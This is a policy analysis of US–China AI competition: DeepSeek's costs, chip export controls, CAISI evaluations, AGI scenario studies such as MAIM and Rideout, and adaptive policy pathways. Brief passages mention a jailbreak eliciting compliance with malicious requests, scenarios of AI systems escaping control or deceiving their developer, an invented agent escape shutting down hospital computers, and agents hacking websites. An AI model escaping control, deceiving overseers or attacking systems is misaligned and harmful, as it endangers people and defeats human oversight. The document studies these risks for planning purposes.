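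If the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by three-quarters each year, matching a $30 million model seven to ten months later would cost between $9 million and $13 million, even for a developer with no special skill. On these rough assumptions, DeepSeek did about twice as well as the trend. That is impressive engineering, but the saving is much smaller than the hundredfold one some readers imagined.

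The releases also gave more evidence about the cost of catching up than about the cost of leading, because DeepSeek reached a level that others had already reached. Moving the frontier forward may still be very expensive, and judging by their spending plans for 2026, the largest American technology companies think so. After January 2025, a strategy that relied on high costs to keep followers away needed revision, but one that relied on American companies outspending everyone to reach the next level did not.

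The releases of V3 and R1 did not test the belief about chip controls, because that belief depends on how good DeepSeek's models would have been if it could have bought any chip it wanted. The releases showed only how good the models were under the controls.

### What the releases implied for chip controls

Analysts filled this gap with their own assumptions. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the crash, argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers short of chips were learning to use them more efficiently. If so, overly broad controls would cost American companies sales and do little for American leadership. Carter Price and Brien Alkire of RAND agreed that the shortage had pushed companies such as DeepSeek toward efficiency.

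The export controls probably did push DeepSeek to become more efficient, but it does not follow that they sped up China's progress in AI. A company can become more efficient because of a shortage and still progress more slowly than it would have with plenty of chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American laboratories could use them on far more hardware.

Heim and Huang, writing in ChinaTalk, thought it too early to call the controls ineffective, because real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023. Until then, Nvidia could sell the H800 to China. If DeepSeek's account of its hardware is accurate, V3 shows what a skilled team could do with chips that China could buy before the rules tightened. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* similarly argued that controls "require patience", and called for better tools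 against smuggling, such as checks on where chips are.

The timing supports this argument, but the argument needs a deadline. Without one, supporters of the controls could dismiss any Chinese success as having come too soon to count.

The argument also depends on knowing which chips DeepSeek used. In February 2025, the University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) concluded that the company had used gaps and delays in the export rules to get its hardware. In April, the university's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) reported no technical evidence of evasion. It could not confirm that DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s, but calculated that the company's methods could have produced the reported efficiencies on them. It also warned that it is hard to infer from a finished model which chips produced it. A model's quality is therefore weak evidence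 about whether its developer obeyed the export rules.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from Brookings and wrote that the releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". If efficiency improves everywhere at a similar pace, whoever has the most chips still benefits most. The argument is reasonable, but Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. Nvidia had the opposite interest because it wanted to sell more chips in China.

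### The distillation dispute

Another possible explanation for R1's low cost is that DeepSeek trained it on outputs from OpenAI's models, and so benefited from what OpenAI had spent developing them. In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 this way.

DeepSeek's own work shows how effective distillation can be. The company fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples that it had compiled while developing R1. The resulting models reasoned better than the standard versions.

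In exchanges with the *Nature* referees, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded in the paper that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They said they had not included such material on purpose.

Huan Sun of Ohio State University found DeepSeek's denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a referee, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure. But other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested that it worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek didn't copy them, and outsiders can't settle the question because DeepSeek has not published its training data.

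R1-Zero is the best evidence for DeepSeek's side, because its gains came from marking answers right or wrong, with no worked examples to copy. Distillation may explain more about V3, whose training data DeepSeek admits contained OpenAI's answers, or about later Chinese models. CNAS analysts describe Chinese campaigns to gain unauthorised access to American models. That charge is broader than the one about R1, and DeepSeek did not address it in its answers to the *Nature* referees.

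### What official tests later found

The US government published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1 came out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reports that one American model cost 35 per cent less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

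Security was a bigger weakness. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This did not seem to deter users, as downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That description warrants caution because his department also runs the export controls and so has a stake in the result. The American models compared also included GPT-5, which was much newer than the original R1.

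CAISI tested V4 Pro, a later DeepSeek model, in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both about two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. On a well-known public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so private ones are usually better evidence of general ability.

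CAISI combined its results into a single score, on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than nine times in ten. Outsiders cannot check the private tests, but CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so its estimate deserves more trust than Lutnick's remark. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

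The eight-month figure falls within the range of seven to ten months that Amodei gave in January 2025. By these two estimates, the gap stayed about the same over those 15 months. It should have narrowed if the controls had simply failed, and begun to widen if they had only needed more time. However, the estimates come from different people using different methods. The gap could also have held steady because Chinese developers lost ground on chips but made it up through distillation, or through the Blackwell chips that a former OpenAI researcher claims they used.

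### Which signposts would have given warning

The main techniques were public well before Nvidia's shares fell. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), Google used a mixture-of-experts design in 2020, and the French company Mistral did so in January 2024, the same month DeepSeek published its own version. DeepSeek then tested its version in V2, the predecessor of V3. During 2024 it also published the scoring method it later used to train R1. V3's training cost had been public for about a month when the shares fell.

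A planner who tracked how many GPU-hours Chinese developers needed to match a given American model would have had the most important number in December. Share prices and app downloads would have revealed the problem only later, when everyone else learned of it. Signs of favour from Beijing came later still. Xi met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and other technology executives on 17 February, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

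The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Many laboratories published mixture-of-experts papers in 2024, and a government that reviewed its China policy after each one would soon have stopped paying attention. Such a paper is a better reason to test the model than to change policy. If CAISI's predecessor had tested V2 as quickly as CAISI later tested V4 Pro, officials might have had months of warning. They would have learned whether DeepSeek's efficiency claims were true, though the result would not have predicted R1.

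Officials had never agreed on what the controls had to achieve, so better warning would not have settled what to do. The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* (2025) argued that export controls can succeed and still miss their ultimate strategic goal. If the goal was to keep the best chips out of China, V3 did not show that the policy had failed, since DeepSeek said it had used a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. If the goal was to keep China more than a year behind, even Amodei's estimate meant that the policy had failed. If the goal was to make China progress more slowly than it otherwise would have, no single release could show success or failure. Brookings could therefore call for narrower controls while Amodei called for stronger ones, without either disputing what DeepSeek had built.

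If officials had written down in 2023 that a gap of less than 12 months on private tests would trigger a review, the review would have begun by early 2025. Officials would first have had to find the cause. Smuggled chips would have called for better enforcement, and distillation for tighter control over who can use American models. If the cause was good engineering on chips that China had bought legally, neither measure would have helped much, and the government would have had to ask whether it could still plan on a long lead.

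## Scenario studies of AGI and national security since 2023

A scenario study starts from stated premises about the future and works out what would happen if they were true. This does not show how likely a future is, so any judgement of its likelihood must come from elsewhere, such as trends, surveys or the writer's own opinion. A vivid story can make a future seem more likely without adding evidence for it.

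An adaptive planner needs a study to state its assumptions, describe the futures that follow from them, identify an observable sign that each future is arriving, and specify which policy should change when that sign appears. Studies of AGI and national security are mainly useful for describing futures. They offer much less on signs, and even less on which policies should change in response.

### How one premise can decide the advice

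Much of the advice in these studies depends on how much a country gains by developing AGI first. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show why with a simple game. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One then develops AGI and receives the larger payoff, while the other adopts it later and receives a smaller one.

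In a simplified version of the game with invented numbers, coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 4. If neither country accelerates, their chances are equal and each can expect 7. A country that accelerates alone wins three times out of four and can expect 8.5, but the extra risk reduces this by 1, to 7.5. Each country therefore does better by accelerating if the other holds back. It also does better by accelerating if the other accelerates, because it can then expect 6 instead of 5.5. As a result, both accelerate and get 6 each, although they would have got 7 each if neither had.

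Now suppose that coming second is worth 8 and everything else, including the danger of the technology, stays the same. If neither country accelerates, each can expect 9, while a country that accelerates alone gets only 8.5, so both do better by holding back.

The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI and that both countries hold the same beliefs about its benefits and risks. These assumptions keep the mathematics manageable, but they rule out scenarios in which AI progress plateaus for a long time or China sees little point in racing.

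*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would reward the first country to get it wanted a more aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI.

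### RAND's eight futures

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world, and ask who would gain. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dan Hendrycks and Daniel Kokotajlo had already published detailed scenarios, and the RAND team wanted to show policymakers the range of possible outcomes. The team drafted scenarios from the existing literature, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them.

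| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: allies cooperate and keep advanced chips from their rivals | *The New '90s*: American AGI arrives more than a year before anyone else's |
| US adversaries gain | *Cold War 2*: only large companies and states can afford AGI, and China draws level | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI suits centralised governments, and China leads in putting it to use |
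| Both lose power | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI is cheap and easy to copy | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems escape human control and work together |
| Development halts or slows | *The Corked Bottle*: an AI accident leads to a treaty that both countries evade | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears permanent decline and takes military action |

Comparing neighbouring scenarios shows which assumptions separate them. In the coalition scenario, AI helps defenders about as much as attackers, so the United States and its allies can let companies use it widely. In *The New '90s*, AI finds security holes much more easily than it fixes them, and Washington takes direct control of development. The United States does well in both, but under very different policies. Officials deciding which scenario to prepare for could watch how quickly companies fix the flaws that AI systems find.

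Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether leading in AI brings any geopolitical advantage, since a country that follows closely might get most of the benefits. They add that a follower without enough compute might be unable to catch up.

The team used assumption-based planning to find signposts, but for each scenario it published mainly a list of assumptions. The paper makes no specific policy recommendations from them, though it ends with broad priorities such as keeping the American lead in research and building alliances. Readers can work out some of the missing signposts from the assumptions. *The New '90s* depends on an American lead of more than a year, and the eight-month gap that CAISI measured in April 2026 falls short of that, if released models are a fair guide. *The Wild Frontier* depends on AGI being cheap, which planners could check by counting GPU-hours, as in DeepSeek's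 case.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Advocates of an American race for superintelligence expect it to bring a decisive military advantage. They want a lead of about two years, which would leave time to slow down for safety work, and fear that a two-month lead would leave none. Some would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted limits, but only once it was clear that the United States would win. That signpost is hard to use because both governments would have to agree that the race was over, and the one about to lose might prefer sabotage to a deal.

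In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think China would refuse to wait. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that the threat of sabotage can keep the peace, and call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

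Their argument begins with AI that does AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of such a system, each working at 100 times human speed, which would amount to about a million researchers. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. A country that developed AI this quickly might learn to locate enemy nuclear submarines or build a missile defence that no retaliation could get through, but if it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals are threatened either way, so they have a reason to stop the project early.

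Governments also have the means to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Satellites can easily spot a large government project, and a rival could respond with anything from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to strikes on the data centre. If each government expects the other to attack any bid for dominance, neither will make one. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

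They reject three other strategies:

- Leaving companies, chips and model weights unrestricted would help terrorists as well as rival states.
- A voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the very capabilities that are supposed to set it off, and because nobody could verify that the other side had stopped.
- A Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a US congressional commission on China has suggested, would be easy to see, easy to attack and alarming to Beijing.

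Alongside deterrence they recommend keeping chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and making more chips at home.

The strategy works only if each government can detect a bid for dominance in time, distinguish it from ordinary commercial AI, disrupt it, and convince the other that it would. There is some reason to doubt the last condition, because a government can have a strong motive for a preventive attack and still decide against it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

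The most serious objection comes from *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down but argues that better monitoring could make covert sabotage steadily harder. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, a government could deter its rival only by threatening a missile strike, which would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence might then be weakest when the leading project was closest to success.

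Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attack as a last resort and propose ways to limit the danger. Governments would tell each other in advance which steps they would take and in what order, put data centres far from cities, and let others see some of what happens inside. These measures would probably reduce deaths and misunderstandings, but they would not restore the covert options, so they answer only part of the objection. The strategy also partly undermines itself, because it asks laboratories to guard their model weights from theft, and some of the same precautions would keep out foreign saboteurs.

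### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND propose a strategy that puts avoiding disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and keeps as many options as possible open for later leaders. The strategy tries neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it. They think an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is itself a serious danger to the United States.

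The strategy's two main parts are making the US AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less, and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. For instance, a developer that kept protected copies of its models in several places might lose weeks of work, rather than the whole project, if a data centre were destroyed. Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from developments that made the Cold War's nuclear rivalry more stable, of which missile submarines are the usual example. Once each side knew that some of its weapons would survive a first strike, it had less reason to fire in a hurry.

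Mueller had set out the reasoning a few months earlier in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A government that wants to avert attacks on its AGI projects can make them hard to damage, threaten to retaliate, or give its rival reasons to be content with the status quo, such as transparency or shared technology. Threatening retaliation is less effective against covert attacks because the victim may be unable to show who did it. Resilience helps even when the attacker stays hidden, so the Rideout strategy has good reason to rely on it.

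This makes the strategy conflict directly with deterrence by sabotage. Under MAIM, each country holds back because it knows its data centres are vulnerable, whereas Rideout would have the United States make its own much harder to attack. If it succeeded, China would lose some of its ability to stop an American bid for dominance, and might reasonably wonder whether such a bid was the purpose. The United States could follow parts of both strategies, but it would have to decide whether to leave its data centres vulnerable.

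A supporter of MAIM could object that keeping data centres intact would do little to protect the United States if superintelligence allowed China to find every American submarine. Frelinger and Mueller partly answer this with the second half of their strategy, the work on countering new weapons. James Fearon answers it more fully in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power would remain too complex to rely on, because nobody could test it under real conditions and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, isolated computer networks and other ways of delivering its weapons.

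Fearon's case is persuasive on nuclear war, where a small chance of failure would deter most leaders. It is less reassuring about other kinds of competition, because a country in second place could keep its nuclear deterrent and still lose markets, allies and secrets to one with far better AI. Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe, so even a technically impossible first strike could provoke a preventive attack if Beijing or Washington feared it enough.

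Rideout therefore also depends on an assumption, that American defences can keep up with weapons that AI helps to improve. Regular exercises in which the newest American models attack those defences would be a sensible signpost. If the defenders began to lose consistently, resilience would no longer be enough, and the government would need to consider mutual limits or some form of deterrence.

### Signs and decisions in the studies

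Some studies are more useful for checking a strategy than for supplying one. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a decisive "wonder weapon", shift the general balance of power, help amateurs build dangerous weapons, act outside human control, or cause instability while countries compete to build it. He suggested judging the next US defence strategy by how well it dealt with all five problems. By this standard, MAIM looks uneven because it addresses wonder weapons and loss of control directly but could add to instability if either side misjudged the other.

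Mitre also described an event that would make an excellent signpost. He asked, without offering an answer, what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones.

In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) argue that the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan is not a comprehensive national strategy. They offer six archetypal strategies to help officials design one. They also identify several "no-regret" steps that would make sense as its foundation, which a government can take without waiting for a signpost.

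| Study | Main assumptions | Futures or problems | Observable sign | Policy attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Superintelligence brings dominance or loss of control, and rivals can see and disrupt a project | Deterrence holds, or a bid for dominance leads to escalation | A rival's bid for superintelligence | Sabotage, by steps announced in advance |
| Pavel and colleagues | AGI is possible and transformative | Eight scenarios | Events within the stories, such as a major AI accident | Broad priorities only |
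| Mitre | AGI is plausible enough to plan for | Five security problems | A model equal to a million top programmers | An open question |
| Frelinger and Mueller | Belief in a lasting first-mover advantage makes racing dangerous | Any path to AGI | Main measures do not wait for one | Build resilience and countermeasures |
| Mazarr and Agachi | AI will reshape national power, perhaps slowly | Six archetypal strategies | No-regret steps do not wait for one | Start with the no-regret steps |

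Three of the five studies in the table include an event that officials could watch for, but only one of these, by Hendrycks and colleagues, links the event to a decision. Its trigger is incomplete, because a government that adopted the strategy would still have to decide how much automated research, on how many chips, counted as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting escalation thresholds among their "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and need continual adjustment.

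Fictional scenarios can depict a trigger without recommending it. In *The Corked Bottle*, damage to critical infrastructure leads to a treaty. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, splits into two endings after evidence emerges that an AI system is deceiving its developer. The company races on in one ending and slows down in the other. To use either trigger, an official would first have to decide how much damage, or how strong a proof of deception, would be enough.

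People can also agree on a signpost, such as a sharp acceleration in progress toward AGI in both countries, and disagree about how to respond. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. An official who agreed with Kreps might welcome the acceleration, while one who agreed with Brundage might treat it as a reason to intervene.

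Their disagreement depends partly on whether competition makes developers more secretive, which can be observed. If laboratories publish less about their capabilities as competition intensifies, a faster race would not bring the clarity Kreps hopes for. Planners should therefore track how much laboratories disclose as well as how fast the race is moving.

Other authors look for conditions on which the camps might agree. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that humanity will benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers remain stable enough to make that possible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. His proposal has more in common with Rideout than with MAIM, but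 restraint needs a partner, whereas Washington could begin much of the work on resilience alone.

### What scenario writers leave out

Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for impact instead of likelihood. This is reasonable, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation, but it gives less attention to undramatic outcomes. They considered a future in which the United States and its adversaries gain power in proportion, then merged it into the scenarios where one side gains more. It should have been a separate scenario, because Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

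The method can also build one group's outlook into every scenario. The RAND interviewees were mainly AI experts, and the team warns that its futures may focus too much on technical matters and share the experts' blind spots. *CFG's Advanced AI possible futures* avoids one of these blind spots by including a plateau, in which AI reaches technical limits and remains useful only for narrow tasks. In this scenario, models still fail at basic reasoning in 2026. CAISI's private tests in April 2026 fit it poorly, since they showed American models still improving. A plateau could still come later, but a planner relying on this version of it should have revised the plan.

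Scenario studies can also assume urgency without examining it. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a one-day scenario exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in the spring of 2025. *CIGI's AI National Security Scenarios* then urged governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, partly because these were becoming more plausible. That may well be right, but the evidence has to come from measurements of AI progress, which a one-day scenario exercise cannot provide.

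Most of these studies also treat each country as one decision-maker, which leaves out disputes within governments. In the game by Abraham and colleagues, governments guide companies' choices and can always speed up by moving resources away from reducing risk. The quarrel between the US Treasury and Commerce departments over Megaspeed suggests that even a trigger that is clear on paper may lead to months of argument about who should respond. Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds and the CNAS report on AGI have the same limitation, since both focus mainly on what Washington should do and not on how long it would take.

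The largest gap in the studies compared here is the lack of China's own view. They come from North America and Europe, so they infer Beijing's motives from the outside. *Mushroom Cloud Computing*, for example, compares China's position with Japan's before Pearl Harbor, when American sanctions led Japanese leaders to believe that war was better than decline. Pavel and colleagues note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, but they do not know how Chinese leaders would weigh these against the fear of falling behind.

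Chinese planners would probably start from different premises, such as the belief that Washington means to hold China back whatever Beijing does. Their scenarios might open with an American attack on a Chinese data centre, or with Washington using a temporary lead to make the chip ban permanent. RAND's eight scenarios include neither. American officials could ask Chinese scholars to write such scenarios for a joint exercise, and would learn which American actions Beijing reads as signposts.

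## Pathways and the points at which a policy stops working

Planners using dynamic adaptive policy pathways, the Dutch planning method, start with a policy and ask under what conditions it would stop meeting its objective and which policies could then replace it. Scenario studies start instead with a possible future.

That condition is the policy's adaptation tipping point. Suppose a dike can cope with one metre of sea-level rise. It will last a hundred years if the sea rises by one centimetre a year, and fifty if it rises by two. The tipping point is one metre either way, and only its date depends on the forecast. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, call this date the policy's "sell-by date". Planners who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on what to measure and what to build next.

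An opportunity tipping point is the condition under which a new action becomes feasible or attractive, for example because its cost has fallen or a trial has succeeded. Planners who watched only for signs that a policy was failing would miss these opportunities.

### How the method works

Haasnoot and colleagues combined two older methods, adaptive policymaking and adaptation pathways. Adaptive policymaking, which builds on assumption-based planning, starts with one basic plan and adds a prepared response to each trigger. The response may be a small correction, or a reassessment of the whole plan if its assumptions have failed. This method offers little help with the order in which to act. Adaptation pathways works out the order by estimating when each policy would fail in many possible futures and drawing the routes from one policy to the next. A government still has to decide which route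 to take.

The combined method has ten steps. Planners define success in measurable terms and compare it with what would happen without new policies. They list possible actions, estimate how long each would work, discard the weak ones and link the rest into pathways. They choose two to four pathways that suit people with different values, and add triggers and corrective actions. Then they write a plan that separates what the government must do now from what can wait. Finally, they carry out the first actions and monitor the results.

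The pathway map looks like a metro map. Each line is a policy, a terminal marks its tipping point, and a transfer station marks a place where planners can switch to another policy. The lines run through time, so planners can't go back. In one example from the 2013 paper, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years. Two of the four replacements would meet the targets for a century in every scenario, and a third would meet them for only about five more years. The fourth would meet them for a century in all scenarios but one, so a government that chose it should know in advance where it could switch to another policy.

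### The Rhine Delta

Haasnoot and colleagues tested the method on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake fed by a branch of the Rhine. In dry summers much of the country uses its water for irrigation and to flush salt out of waterways. To succeed, a plan had to prevent floods and harm to nature for the next hundred years, and keep water shortages to no more than about once in ten years. In the harshest climate scenario summer rainfall fell by 19 per cent. Depending on the scenario, the Dutch population in 2100 could be 12 million or 24 million, compared with 16 million at the time.

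The current plan fails when the lake can no longer meet dry-year demand without more frequent shortages. Haasnoot and colleagues expected this in about thirty years, and thought improvements to the existing system could add about ten more. Water managers could also raise the lake's level by 10 centimetres in spring without rebuilding anything, and draw the extra water down over the summer. That would work until 2050 to 2060. Once dry-year demand outgrew the extra 10 centimetres, they would need to raise the lake by 60 centimetres and adapt the region's waterworks. That would work until 2070 to 2090. After that, a rise of 1.1 metres would be enough until beyond 2100.

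The government could go straight to 1.1 metres, but this would be expensive, would drown shallow waters that wildlife depends on, and might prove unnecessary. It can wait, as long as nobody makes the later step impossible. The plan therefore suggests limiting building where a higher lake would cause trouble, even though the large rise is not needed before 2080. Choosing to control floods by keeping the lake at its present level and pumping excess water into the sea would also rule out raising the level to store more.

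People with different values can share the first part of a pathway. Someone who wants the government to control water levels and someone who would rather have farmers grow drought-tolerant crops can both start with more efficient water use, and put off their disagreement until it is no longer enough.

The dates are rough because Haasnoot and colleagues had no fast model of the area and relied on expert judgement and earlier studies. Newer modelling suggested that their dates fit a stricter target of one shortage in a hundred years. With the target of one shortage in ten years, the current plan would last about fifty years instead of thirty. Changing the target therefore moved the tipping point by about two decades, with no change in the climate.

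### An illustrative map for US AI policy

The table below applies the method to four American postures. The example is invented, and its thresholds and preparation times are rough guesses.

| Posture | Objective | Fails when | Time to prepare its successor | Options it closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny advanced chips | Keep China short of compute, so that its best models stay at least six months behind | The gap falls below six months because Chinese factories make enough chips as good as the H200 | Licensed sales: six months | Later sales, if Chinese buyers switch to domestic chips for good |
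| Sell older chips under licence | Keep Chinese developers buying American chips, and keep orders away from Chinese chipmakers | Chinese buyers no longer want the chips that Washington will sell | Incident reporting: two years | A complete ban, because Washington can't recall chips it has let go |
| Compete while reporting incidents to each other | Stop an accident in one country from harming the other or looking like an attack | Harm spreads faster than the governments can warn each other | Mutual limits: five years or more | Few, though neither side can take back what it has disclosed |
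| Accept mutual limits with verification | Keep both countries from building AI that nobody can control | A country could break the limits and gain a decisive lead before inspectors noticed | Competition with strong defences: one to two years | Racing ahead, and some secrecy about data centres |

Every route on the Dutch map meets the same targets, but the four postures here each have their own objective, because a government that can no longer keep China short of chips has to settle for another goal. The postures share only the broader aim of avoiding both an AI disaster and a Chinese advantage that the United States cannot counter.

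The postures can also overlap, and by November 2026 Washington was combining the first three. Besides the safety channel, the two governments had agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The order of the rows shows which posture Washington would mainly have to rely on as the earlier ones stopped working.

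Some evidence supports the order of the preparation times, though not the exact figures. The remote-access rule took effect within days, so Washington can change chip policy quickly once officials agree. Incident reporting needs more groundwork. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills on the subject have stalled. They put CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no specialised testing body, despite its government's broad power over companies. One investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wondered whether the September text even defines an "incident".

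Mutual limits are further off. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time, and Kyle Chan of Brookings told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Following one path

Suppose, again with invented dates, that Washington withdraws the H200 licences in 2027 and denies China every advanced chip. In 2029, private tests show that the best Chinese models are only four months behind. Officials first look for the cause. Smuggling or distillation would call for a correction, such as better enforcement, rather than a change of policy. But if inspectors of the Chinese market find that local factories now make H200-class chips in quantity, denying China the H200 costs Nvidia sales without slowing China down.

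Washington switches to the second policy and licenses Blackwell chips, by then an older generation. Chinese developers buy them because they are better than the local chips, and Chinese chipmakers lose orders. In 2031 the local chips catch up again and Blackwell sales nearly stop. To win the buyers back, Washington would have to license chips as good as the ones US laboratories use. Chip exports no longer give Washington much influence over Chinese AI, so avoiding accidents now matters more than slowing China down.

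Incident reporting has to be working by then. If preparing it takes two years, the two governments must start by 2029, just after Washington gives up the ban.

Then, in 2033, an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company and shuts down hospital computers in several American cities within an hour. Beijing honestly reports the escape two hours later. The report prevents a military response but comes too late to protect the hospitals. Both governments decide that warnings are no longer enough, and that neither country should run such agents until it can contain them.

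If verification takes five years to develop, work on it should have begun by 2028, while the chip ban still seemed to be working. Research on verification, like the Dutch rules on building near the lake, costs little compared with the policy it makes possible. A government that puts off the research may be unable to use that policy when it needs to.

The path could also change without any failure. An opportunity tipping point would occur if engineers found a reliable way to confirm the size of a training run without revealing anything about the model, because the two governments could then consider limits years earlier. Accidents can create similar opportunities in politics. OpenAI's admission that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, drew attention to the risks that the incident channel is meant to handle. In the Dutch case, Haasnoot and colleagues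 expected more public support for new waterworks after a dry year and advised planners to have their proposals ready.

### When the rival responds

A chip ban may well make a rival work harder, which changes how long the ban stays effective. The Dutch don't face this problem with dikes, because building a dike doesn't make the sea rise faster.

Suppose Chinese chips have a quarter of the H200's performance, so they need to double twice to match it. If performance doubles every two years, the ban on H200s stops working after four years. If the ban leads Beijing and Chinese companies to spend more, and performance then doubles every eighteen months, it stops working after three. A planner who used the doubling time from before the ban would overestimate its useful life by a year. American restrictions on chipmaking equipment might delay the sell-by date, unless they also led to more spending.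 The planner therefore has to estimate a separate sell-by date for each combination of policies, taking into account the likely response to each.

Beijing has its own pathways map. A Chinese plan to rely on licensed American chips fails once Chinese leaders think Washington may cut off supplies. Beijing might then tell its companies to buy Chinese chips, and Washington's policy of licensed sales would reach its tipping point even if American chips were still better. Every time either government switches policies, it affects the other's map. A rival can also stop just short of a known threshold, which makes signposts harder to choose.

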